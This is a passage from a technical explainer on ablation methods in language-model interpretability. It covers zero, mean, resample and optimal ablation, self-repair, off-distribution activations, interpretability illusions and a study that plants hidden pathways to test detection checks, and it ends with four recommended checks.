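Their main conclusions also held. They measured a circuit's necessity as how much more accuracy the model lost from ablating the circuit than from ablating random components of the same number and type, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Averaged over models and tasks, necessity was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means for one attribution method, and 0.11 and 0.14 for the other. The first method's circuits of heads and MLP layers were hardly specific to their tasks with either kind of ablation. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only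 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit when using zeros, and by 1.6 points more when using means.

Li and Subramani also report that such circuits are consistent: the same components recur across examples of a task. The choice between zero and mean ablation does not affect this result, because they counted which components received high attribution scores.

Zero and mean ablation agree less generally than a correlation of 0.97 suggests. The correlation compares the damage from ablating whole sets of components that the attribution method had already chosen, so it doesn't show that the two ablations would rank individual components alike. The sets were also large, since a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components is about 23. One attribution method chose almost only MLP layers for its circuits in the two Gemma models, which have 26 MLP layers each. Losing most of these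 layers probably ruins a model whatever replaces them. Comparing each circuit with random components also cancels some of the general harm that zero ablation does.

The attribution method mattered far more than the replacement value. For the same task, the two methods produced circuits of heads and MLP layers that shared only 23 percent of their combined components. The first method's circuits for two different tasks shared more, at 56 percent.

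### Removing components and keeping only them

The choice of replacement usually matters more when a researcher keeps a few components and ablates the rest. In Oskin's tests, zeros and means gave similar results when he removed the components credited with a prediction, but when he kept only those components, the model still made the prediction far more often with zeros.

One reason is the number of constants involved. Suppose each component's contribution to the output has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and the contributions are uncorrelated. Ablating n of them does damage of n with means and n + (0.1n)² with zeros:

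| Components ablated | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

A few small constants have little effect, but a thousand with the same sign add up to much more than the information the components carry. If the signs are mixed, the constants partly cancel, and their combined effect grows more slowly.

This example makes zeros look worse than means, while they looked better in Oskin's test, because he counted surviving predictions instead of measuring the total change in the output. Suppose a token's lead over its nearest rival is the sum of +3 from the circuit and −2 from everything else, so the token wins by 1. On an average input, the circuit contributes 0.5 and everything else −4. The lead after each ablation is then:

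| Test | Zeros | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit | −2 | −1.5 |
| Keep only the circuit | +3 | −1 |

Removing the circuit makes the token lose under both zero ablation and mean ablation. Keeping the circuit and ablating everything else makes the token lose under mean ablation but win under zero ablation by a wide margin, larger than in the intact model.

García-Carrasco and colleagues found a large difference in the opposite direction when they pruned GPT-2 small down to the components needed to complete three-letter acronyms. With zero ablation, they could remove up to about 20 percent of the parameters, excluding those that convert between tokens and vectors, before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33 percent and kept 100 percent accuracy, leaving two attention heads and all the MLP layers. They suggest that zeroing a component is more likely to disturb later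 components, so the procedure has to keep more components.

The pruned models also lacked many of the heads researchers had identified by hand as important. When the MLP layers were left intact, the pruned models contained on average 20 percent of those heads for the acronym task, 57 percent for the indirect-object task and 38 percent for a task about ranges of years. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute very little, and that others seemed important under a different ablation but can be replaced by their means. So a head can belong to a circuit under resampling but not under mean ablation without either study being wrong.

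#### Judging a circuit made by hand

Li and Janson found that the replacement can also change whether an existing circuit looks good. They divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections between components and searched separately under each replacement for small sets that could do the indirect-object task. When they kept 1,000 connections, the gap with optimal constants was 62 percent lower than with means, 32 percent lower than with counterfactual activations and 88 percent lower than with resampled activations.

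They then compared the circuits found by search with the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29 percent lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other replacements, the search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84 to 85 percent lower. So the manual circuit looks close to the best possible for its size under optimal ablation, but poor under the others.

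Li and Janson count the manual circuit's near-optimal score under optimal ablation as evidence for the method, because researchers built the circuit from a detailed study of the model and it probably includes the parts that matter. This is reasonable, but fitted constants can also make up for some of what a mediocre circuit lacks and bring its score closer to that of the best circuit. If random circuits of the same size also scored as nearly optimal, the manual circuit's score would be weak evidence for the method.

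#### Small sets that are enough

The difference between replacing components with zeros and replacing them with other values can shrink if the researcher searches for a new circuit under each replacement. Oskin counted each neuron and each single number within an attention head as a component, for a total of 46,080. He then looked for the smallest set of components that still produces the model's prediction when everything else at that token is set to zero. The median set had eight components. Eight random components failed in all 115 cases he tried, and the eight with the largest contributions to the prediction succeeded in only 7 percent.

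Oskin also ran a search with a more realistic background than zeros. A fixed linear map estimated what each layer would normally add, given the state it received, and the search looked for components that were sufficient with these estimates as the background. The median set had 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. The linear map's output depends on the current input, so this background can carry useful information that a mean couldn't. Oskin excluded the most obvious cases, the quarter of predictions that the map got right by itself.

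More than one set of components can be sufficient. When Oskin started the search from random components instead, it succeeded about as often and found sets of the same median size. But the sets from the two starting points overlapped by only 31 percent on average, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common. Many components could therefore appear essential in one successful search and be absent from another.

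Such tests also need many examples. In an early comparison on 28 predictions, a circuit that Oskin had traced backwards from the output preserved 54 percent of predictions, while the same number of top contributors preserved 32 percent. On 150 predictions, the circuit preserved 60 percent and the top contributors preserved 65 percent.

#### Restoring one component at a time

A researcher can also damage the input, then restore components one at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the usual method adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". Li and Janson instead replaced those vectors with a constant, trained so that restoring the component recovers as much of the answer as possible.

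In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, this changed which layers stood out. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability with the constant, while the best group of five layers recovered 20.2 percent with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. The recovery was concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise, which made most layers seem to help a little. Training the constant favours high scores, so it can't explain why the middle layers scored lower with the constant than with noise.

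### Self-repair and small gaps

A component can be important in the intact model even if its gap is small under every replacement. Suppose a main head adds 6 to the correct answer's score and another head adds 2. A backup head normally adds nothing, but adds 5 if the main head's contribution is missing. The intact score is 8, and removing the main head's contribution lowers it only to 7.

| Ablated | Score | Drop |
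|---|---|---|
| Main head | 7 | 1 |
| Backup head | 8 | 0 |
| Other head | 6 | 2 |
| Main and backup heads | 2 | 6 |

Ablating one head at a time ranks the other head above the main head, although the main head contributes three times as much in the intact model. The backup head appears useless, but because of it, the model loses 1 point instead of 6 when the main head is ablated.

Wang and colleagues encountered self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, when ablating three name-copying heads hardly hurt GPT-2 small's performance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a model recalling facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout explained self-repair, but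 the effect also appeared in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text instead of a single task. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete. It varied a lot between prompts and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed. They identified two causes. Removing a head's output changes the rescaling of the final stream, and some neurons that normally lower the answer's score lower it less once the head is gone.

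To measure self-repair, we can compare the drop in the answer's score with the contribution that the ablation removed:

share repaired = 1 − drop in the answer's score ÷ contribution removed

For the main head, this is 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a prediction. The score fell by 42, 50 and 47 percent, respectively, of what those components had contributed, so the model made up for about half of the loss.

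He attributes this to the remaining components computing something different, but some of it probably comes from the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda describe. Removing components shortens the final stream, so the rescaling can raise the scores of all tokens together. Oskin therefore recommends measuring damage by the difference between the answer's score and the highest score among the other tokens, because adding the same amount to every score leaves that difference unchanged.

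The amount of self-repair may also depend on the replacement. Suppose a backup head copies a name only if no earlier head has written one. Zeroing the main head would activate the backup. Resampling the main head's activation might not, because the main head would still write a name, though a different one. The gap would then be larger under resampling, partly because the main head writes the wrong name and partly because the backup doesn't copy the correct one.

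Small gaps can have other causes. Two components may both do a job that needs only one of them, so removing either one alone changes nothing, even though no later component adjusts. A component may also help on half of the inputs and hurt equally on the other half. These effects can average out to zero if the loss compares predictions with the correct answers, but not if it is the KL divergence from the intact model. Finally, a component may do nothing on the chosen inputs but be essential on others.

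Researchers can account for backups by averaging a component's effect over different sets of other ablated components. Li and Janson note that some researchers do this with Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors, and that the method works with any replacement value. For the three heads above, we average the extra drop each head causes over every order of ablating them. The main head causes a drop of 1 if it is ablated before the backup and 6 if it is ablated after, for an average of 3.5. The backup causes a drop of 0 if it is ablated before the main head and 5 if it is ablated after, for an average of 2.5. The other head always causes a drop of 2.

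The main head now ranks first, and the three values add up to the full score of 8. But the backup, which contributes nothing in the intact model, ranks above the other head. Shapley values therefore suit a researcher who wants to know what the model could use if parts of it failed. Ablating the main head while holding all later components at their original outputs is a better way to find out what the intact model does, and it gives a drop of 6. Calculating exact Shapley values also requires testing every subset of components. Three heads have only eight subsets, but GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP layers have about 10⁴⁷, so a researcher can test only a sample.

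## Checking whether an ablation has taken the model off its distribution

When a backup head starts copying names because a researcher has ablated the main head, the model no longer works as it did before the edit. An ablation can also put the model in an off-distribution state, where its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

### How ablations produce unnatural states

Suppose a component represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, with midnight at (1, 0), six in the morning at (0, 1), noon at (−1, 0) and six in the evening at (0, −1). If all times are equally common, the mean is the centre of the circle. Mean ablation therefore replaces the component's output with a point at distance 1 from everything the component ever outputs.

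A top-1 projection flattens the circle onto a diameter. If it keeps the first coordinate, midnight and noon stay where they are, while six in the morning and six in the evening both move to the centre. Averaged over the day, the projected points are 0.36 away from the circle.

If the activations filled the whole disc instead, values at the centre and along the diameter would be ordinary, so neither edit would be unnatural. A ring and a disc can have the same mean and principal components, so a researcher has to look at the recorded activations to tell them apart.

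Later components rescale the residual stream before reading it, so ablating one component also changes the size of everything else they read. Suppose a component's activation has length 3 on some input, and the rest of the stream has length 4 and is at right angles to it. The whole stream then has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the rest to length 4/5 = 0.8. If the component's mean activation is zero, mean ablation cuts the total length from 5 to 4, so after rescaling the rest has length 4/4 = 1, which is 25 percent more than before.

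Such a change may be well outside the normal range. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these lengths vary little across inputs in trained models.

Mean ablation also tends to shorten activations. Their average squared length is the squared length of their mean plus their total variance, and mean ablation removes the variance. Top-k projection keeps the mean and the variance along the first k principal components, and resample ablation preserves the component's average squared length. The residual stream can still get longer if the ablated component normally cancels part of what other components have written to it.

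### Whether being off-distribution is the right test

Researchers who ablate inputs, such as the pixels of a picture, can avoid unnatural combinations by drawing the replacement from values that fit the surrounding pixels. This doesn't work as well inside a network, where a neuron's neighbours almost determine its value. Any replacement that fits them is close to the original, so the ablation removes almost nothing.

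Li and Janson conclude that it often makes no sense to speak of an out-of-distribution problem for internal components, because nearly any edit would have it. They prefer to ask whether the edit causes spoofing, the harm from false or contradictory information. Their test is more lenient in one way and stricter in another, as the three-number component with y = x1 + 2·x3 shows:

- Replacing (10, 3, 1) with (10, 500, 1) writes a value that never occurs, but y stays at 12. The edit is off-distribution and does no harm.
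- Replacing (10, 3, 1) with (10, 3, −1) writes a perfectly ordinary value, but y falls to 8. The edit makes the model treat the input as a different one.

Spoofing is the better criterion for measuring the damage from lost information, but it is hard to observe directly and concerns only harm. An ablation can also produce a small gap by activating an unused mechanism. In that case there may be no spoofing, but the gap would still mislead someone trying to explain the intact model. Checking for unnatural states can catch some of these cases.

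### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) accept that edits routinely produce unnatural states and try to distinguish the harmless ones from those they call pernicious.

They first prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre.

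A set avoids this only if it contains every combination of its permitted coordinate values. If swaps never leave the set, we can build any such combination by starting with an activation that has the desired first value, then swapping in the second value from another activation, then the third, and so on. Every step stays in the set, so the final combination belongs to it too. If the set also has no holes or dents, it is a box with its sides along the axes.

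The proof doesn't extend to mean ablation. Replacing a coordinate with its mean of zero never takes an activation off the disc, because it moves the activation towards the centre, but it almost always takes an activation off the ring in the time-of-day example.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common edits move activations in language models of seven or eight billion parameters. One edit adds the difference between two groups' mean activations, another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third swaps values along trained directions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. All three edits produced a larger distance than the baseline between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

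#### Edits that change nothing and edits that open a new route

A change v to an activation is harmless, for many purposes, if the later computation gives the same result with it as without it:

f(x + v) = f(x) for every natural activation x

In the three-number example, any change to x2 meets this condition. Grant and colleagues add that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change can leave the final output the same but alter intermediate steps, which matters if the claim is about those steps.

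A pernicious change affects behaviour through a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs, h1 to h4, and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network adds up the three units and outputs class A if the total is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two possible activations. The edit is meant to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

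| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

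The edit gives the intended answer in both cases, but in case 1 it does so only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the edit had used the network's normal way of recognising class A.

The last row, which is an addition to their example, shows a different way for an average to fail. Replacing a class A activation with the mean of class A should keep the information that the input belongs to A. But each class A activation turns on a different unit, and their average is too weak to turn on either, so the network chooses B. Mean ablation can therefore cause errors by leaving every normal pathway inactive, even without activating a hidden one.

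This row also shows a weakness in one of the safeguards that Grant and colleagues suggest. The safeguard moves an edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural activations from the intended class. This turns off unit 3 in their example, but it would leave every class mean unchanged, because a mean is already a mixture of natural activations.

Some pernicious changes affect the output only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that pushes the output towards it. When the context value is between 0.75 and 1, natural activations never produce C, but the edit in case 1 does, because unit 3 also contributes to C. An edit that looks safe on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another, and nobody can test every context.

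#### A penalty on unnatural activations

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for edits that swap values along trained directions. If the swap works, the edited activation should represent a known combination of values. They average natural activations that have this combination and penalize the edited activation's distance from that average.

In a small artificial task, the earth mover's distance was 0.007 after training on a version of this penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after training on the model's answers. More than 99 percent of swaps still gave the expected answer. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, adding a mild penalty to the usual training also reduced the distance without reducing the share of swaps that gave the expected answer. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, larger distances were associated with worse performance on classes left out of training, and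 distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in that performance.

Grant and colleagues call this penalty a first step, because it shrinks every divergence, including harmless ones, and doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. It also pulls activations towards an average, which may itself be unnatural, as it is for the circle. Ordinary mean ablation has nothing to train, so the penalty has no obvious use there, but one could add a similar penalty when searching for an optimal constant.

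### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues had already described a specific way for an edit to open a new route. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2·h2 + h3

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit dormant.

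Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and we replace the value along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 with its value for an input of 5. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The model behaves as if we had overwritten its representation of the input, although h3 is still 1. The cause is the same leak as in the earlier swap along the direction halfway between x1 and x2.

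They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They swapped activations between prompts that differed only in which name came first, and measured the percentage of the correct name's lead over the wrong name that disappeared.

| What they swapped | Lead removed |
|---|---|
| The whole activation of one MLP layer | −8% |
| A trained direction in that activation | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% |

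It would be strange if one direction of an activation carried information about the names' order and the whole activation didn't. The third row explains the result. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions in its activation have no effect on its output. Much of the trained direction's effect depended on variation in those directions. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream, where they had independent reasons to expect this information. It removed 140.7 percent of the lead, and still removed 127.5 percent after a similar trim.

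In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Makelov and colleagues concede part of the first point for their three-unit network. If we rotate its coordinates, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the original signal direction splits into an ignored part and a dormant part. Nothing in the network makes either description more correct. In GPT-2 small, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activation with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model, so the distinction is less arbitrary there. How often such illusions occur in practice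 is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the toy network or the objection to it.

### Planting hidden pathways

Testing methods for detecting a wrong mechanism requires a model in which the wrong mechanism is known. In the September 2026 preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen build hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit reads one direction in a later layer and turns on only when the value along that direction exceeds the highest value reached on any test prompt. The pathways therefore don't change the model's answers to those prompts.

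Liu and Chen edited activations to change the model's answer on two tasks. One task is to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other is to choose "he" or "she". They made about 1.4 million edits across 928 combinations of model, task, location and pathway, then switched the planted units off. If an edit had produced the intended answer but the answer reverted when the units were off, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

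They compared two kinds of test. The first measures how unusual the edited activation is at the site of the edit, for example by its distance to the nearest natural activation. Another version of this test, local PCA, fits principal components to the nearest natural activations and measures the edited activation's distance to the flat surface those components span.

Their own test looks at later layers instead. It works as follows:

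1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end.
2. Run the model with the edit, but push any neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest end of it.
3. Measure how much of the answer's lead disappears, as a fraction of a typical lead on natural prompts.

If most of the lead disappears, the answer depended on activity that doesn't occur on natural prompts with that answer. The table gives each test's AUROC, the probability that it scores a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one (0.5 is chance). Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

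| Test | Single neurons leave their range | Every neuron stays in its range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest activation, or local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Keeping later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Same, after projecting onto nearby natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distances did worse than guessing in most cases, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. The distances did better, at 0.53 to 0.84, when the comparison included edits that failed to change the answer. They can help identify edits that rely on a hidden pathway, but they are a poor guide to which successful edits to trust.

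Liu and Chen acknowledge that the downstream test's high scores are partly a result of the experiment's design. Some of the planted units are always off on natural prompts, so keeping them in range switches them off, which is nearly how the experiment defines a wrong mechanism. The right-hand column reports a more informative test, in which the pathway spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural. Projecting onto nearby natural activity helped in the larger models, except on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, where no test was reliably better than guessing. Detecting such combinations remains an unsolved problem.

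The individual scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one test's score changed by 0.21.

They also looked for hidden pathways in the original models. With standard edits, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem is uncommon in practice, but only for pathways that push single neurons outside their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, and at most 2.6 percent when none did.

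The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B for directions that could change the verb without using the top principal component or the direction that ordinary training had found. The search succeeded 154 times, and 49 of those successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen describe these as candidates because nobody knows which mechanism the unmodified model uses.

### Applying the results to mean and principal-component ablation

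These studies tested patching, differences between means, autoencoder reconstructions and trained directions. None of them tested mean ablation or principal-component ablation, so their results apply to those methods only by inference, and some apply better than others.

The subspace illusion shouldn't occur in its pure form within a single component. A dormant direction is one along which the activation never varies, so mean ablation doesn't change the activation along it. The direction is also orthogonal to every principal component with nonzero variance, so projecting onto those components or removing them doesn't change the activation along it either. This holds only if the activation is also constant along that direction on the test inputs.

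The protection doesn't extend to combinations of components. Grant and colleagues give an example in which two parts of an activation always cancel:

y = h1 − h2 + ½·h3 + ½·h4

Suppose the activation is either (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives y = 1, or (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives y = −1. The model decides by the sign of y, and h1 and h2 have no net effect on y. If we treat h2 as a separate component and replace it with its mean of 2, y becomes 0 in both cases. The model can no longer decide, so h2 seems to carry all the information. But y changed only because the ablation shifted h1 − h2, which is always 0 in the intact model, to −1 or 1. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but partial cancellation would have a similar, weaker effect.

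Distances measured at the site of the edit are probably even less useful for mean ablation than for patching. Suppose activations have 768 independent, normally distributed entries, each with a variance of 1. Almost every activation is then about √768 ≈ 28 from the mean, while two random activations are about √1,536 ≈ 39 apart. A nearest-neighbour test would therefore rate the mean as more natural than a real activation, even though almost no real activations lie near it.

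Trained edits seem especially likely to work through hidden pathways. On the gender task, some directions were trained with the planted pathways present. When single neurons could leave their range, 81 to 100 percent of these directions' successes came mostly from those pathways. Optimal ablation also trains its replacement value, so it probably carries more of this risk than mean ablation, although substituting a single constant is a less flexible edit than swapping values along a direction.

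An ablation also has no intended answer, so it can mislead in two ways, and the checks have to cover both. The gap between the intact and ablated runs may be large because the edit caused activity that doesn't occur in any intact run, or small because a mechanism the intact model doesn't use produced the answer.

### Four checks, in order

#### Coherence of the output

The first check is to measure the ablated model's loss on ordinary text unrelated to the task and read some of what it writes. If the text is incoherent, as it was when Lamparth and Reuel ablated the first MLP of GPT-2 Medium, the later checks are hardly worth running. Ablating fewer components or restricting the edit to the relevant tokens may help.

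Passing this check is only weak reassurance. In Liu and Chen's experiments, every success that came from the wrong mechanism gave the answer a working model would have given to the other prompt.

#### Activation norms

An experimenter can record the length of the residual stream at each later layer while the intact model reads a few thousand texts, and find the range that covers 99 percent of tokens. They can then count how many tokens fall outside this range in the ablated model. About 1 percent would fall outside it even without the ablation. The first token needs its own range if the model has massive activations there.

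If the lengths have changed, the researcher can measure how much this matters by rerunning the ablated model with the intact run's lengths in each rescaling step. In the earlier example, later components would still divide by 5 instead of 4, and the rest of the stream would keep its normal strength. If the gap shrinks a lot, much of the damage came from the rescaling. The rerun also puts the model in an unnatural state, so it is better to report both gaps.

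#### Downstream activity

One check is to record the range of each later neuron on intact runs, as Liu and Chen did, and count the neurons that fall outside their ranges after the ablation. This count needs a baseline, because some neurons will be outside their ranges even in the intact model. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, so if each range leaves out 0.1 percent of values at each end, about 74 neurons per token will be outside without any ablation.

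Next, run the ablated model while keeping later neurons in range, and compare the gaps:

- If the gap shrinks, some of the damage depended on activity that the intact model doesn't show.
- If the gap grows, unusual activity was making up for some of the damage.
- If the gap hardly changes, neither effect is large, at least for neurons considered one at a time.

Keeping neurons in range should have almost no effect on the intact model, which is worth confirming first. The test is likely to be less sensitive for ablations than it was for Liu and Chen. They could use separate ranges for each answer, but ordinary text has no such groups, so the ranges are wider. Their version also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. Other components may compensate for the restriction, as they do for an ablation.

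#### Agreement across replacement values

One check is to repeat the ablation with the mean from another reference distribution, with resampled activations and, if there is enough compute, with an optimal constant. These replacements put the model in different unnatural states, so a large gap that appears with only one of them probably comes from that value. The gaps needn't be equal. In the linear model, resampling gives twice the gap that the mean does, so only a ratio far from 2 suggests a nonlinear effect.

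For top-k projection, one can fill the discarded directions with values from another input instead of the mean. This keeps the activation's usual length on average, but it can combine values that don't normally occur together. On the time-of-day circle, combining the first coordinate of midnight with the second coordinate of six in the morning gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, as in the proof by Grant and colleagues. If the gap is similar with both fillings, it is less likely to depend on how either one distorts the activation.

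Different replacements can also agree because they all break the same relationship. In the example where h1 and h2 cancel, replacing h2 with its mean causes a mean squared change of 1 in y, no other constant causes a smaller change, and a random draw causes a change of 2. These results fit the linear pattern perfectly and make h2 look like the source of the decision. But replacing both h1 and h2 with their means causes no change. Ablating a component together with the components whose outputs are most strongly correlated with its own is therefore a useful check.
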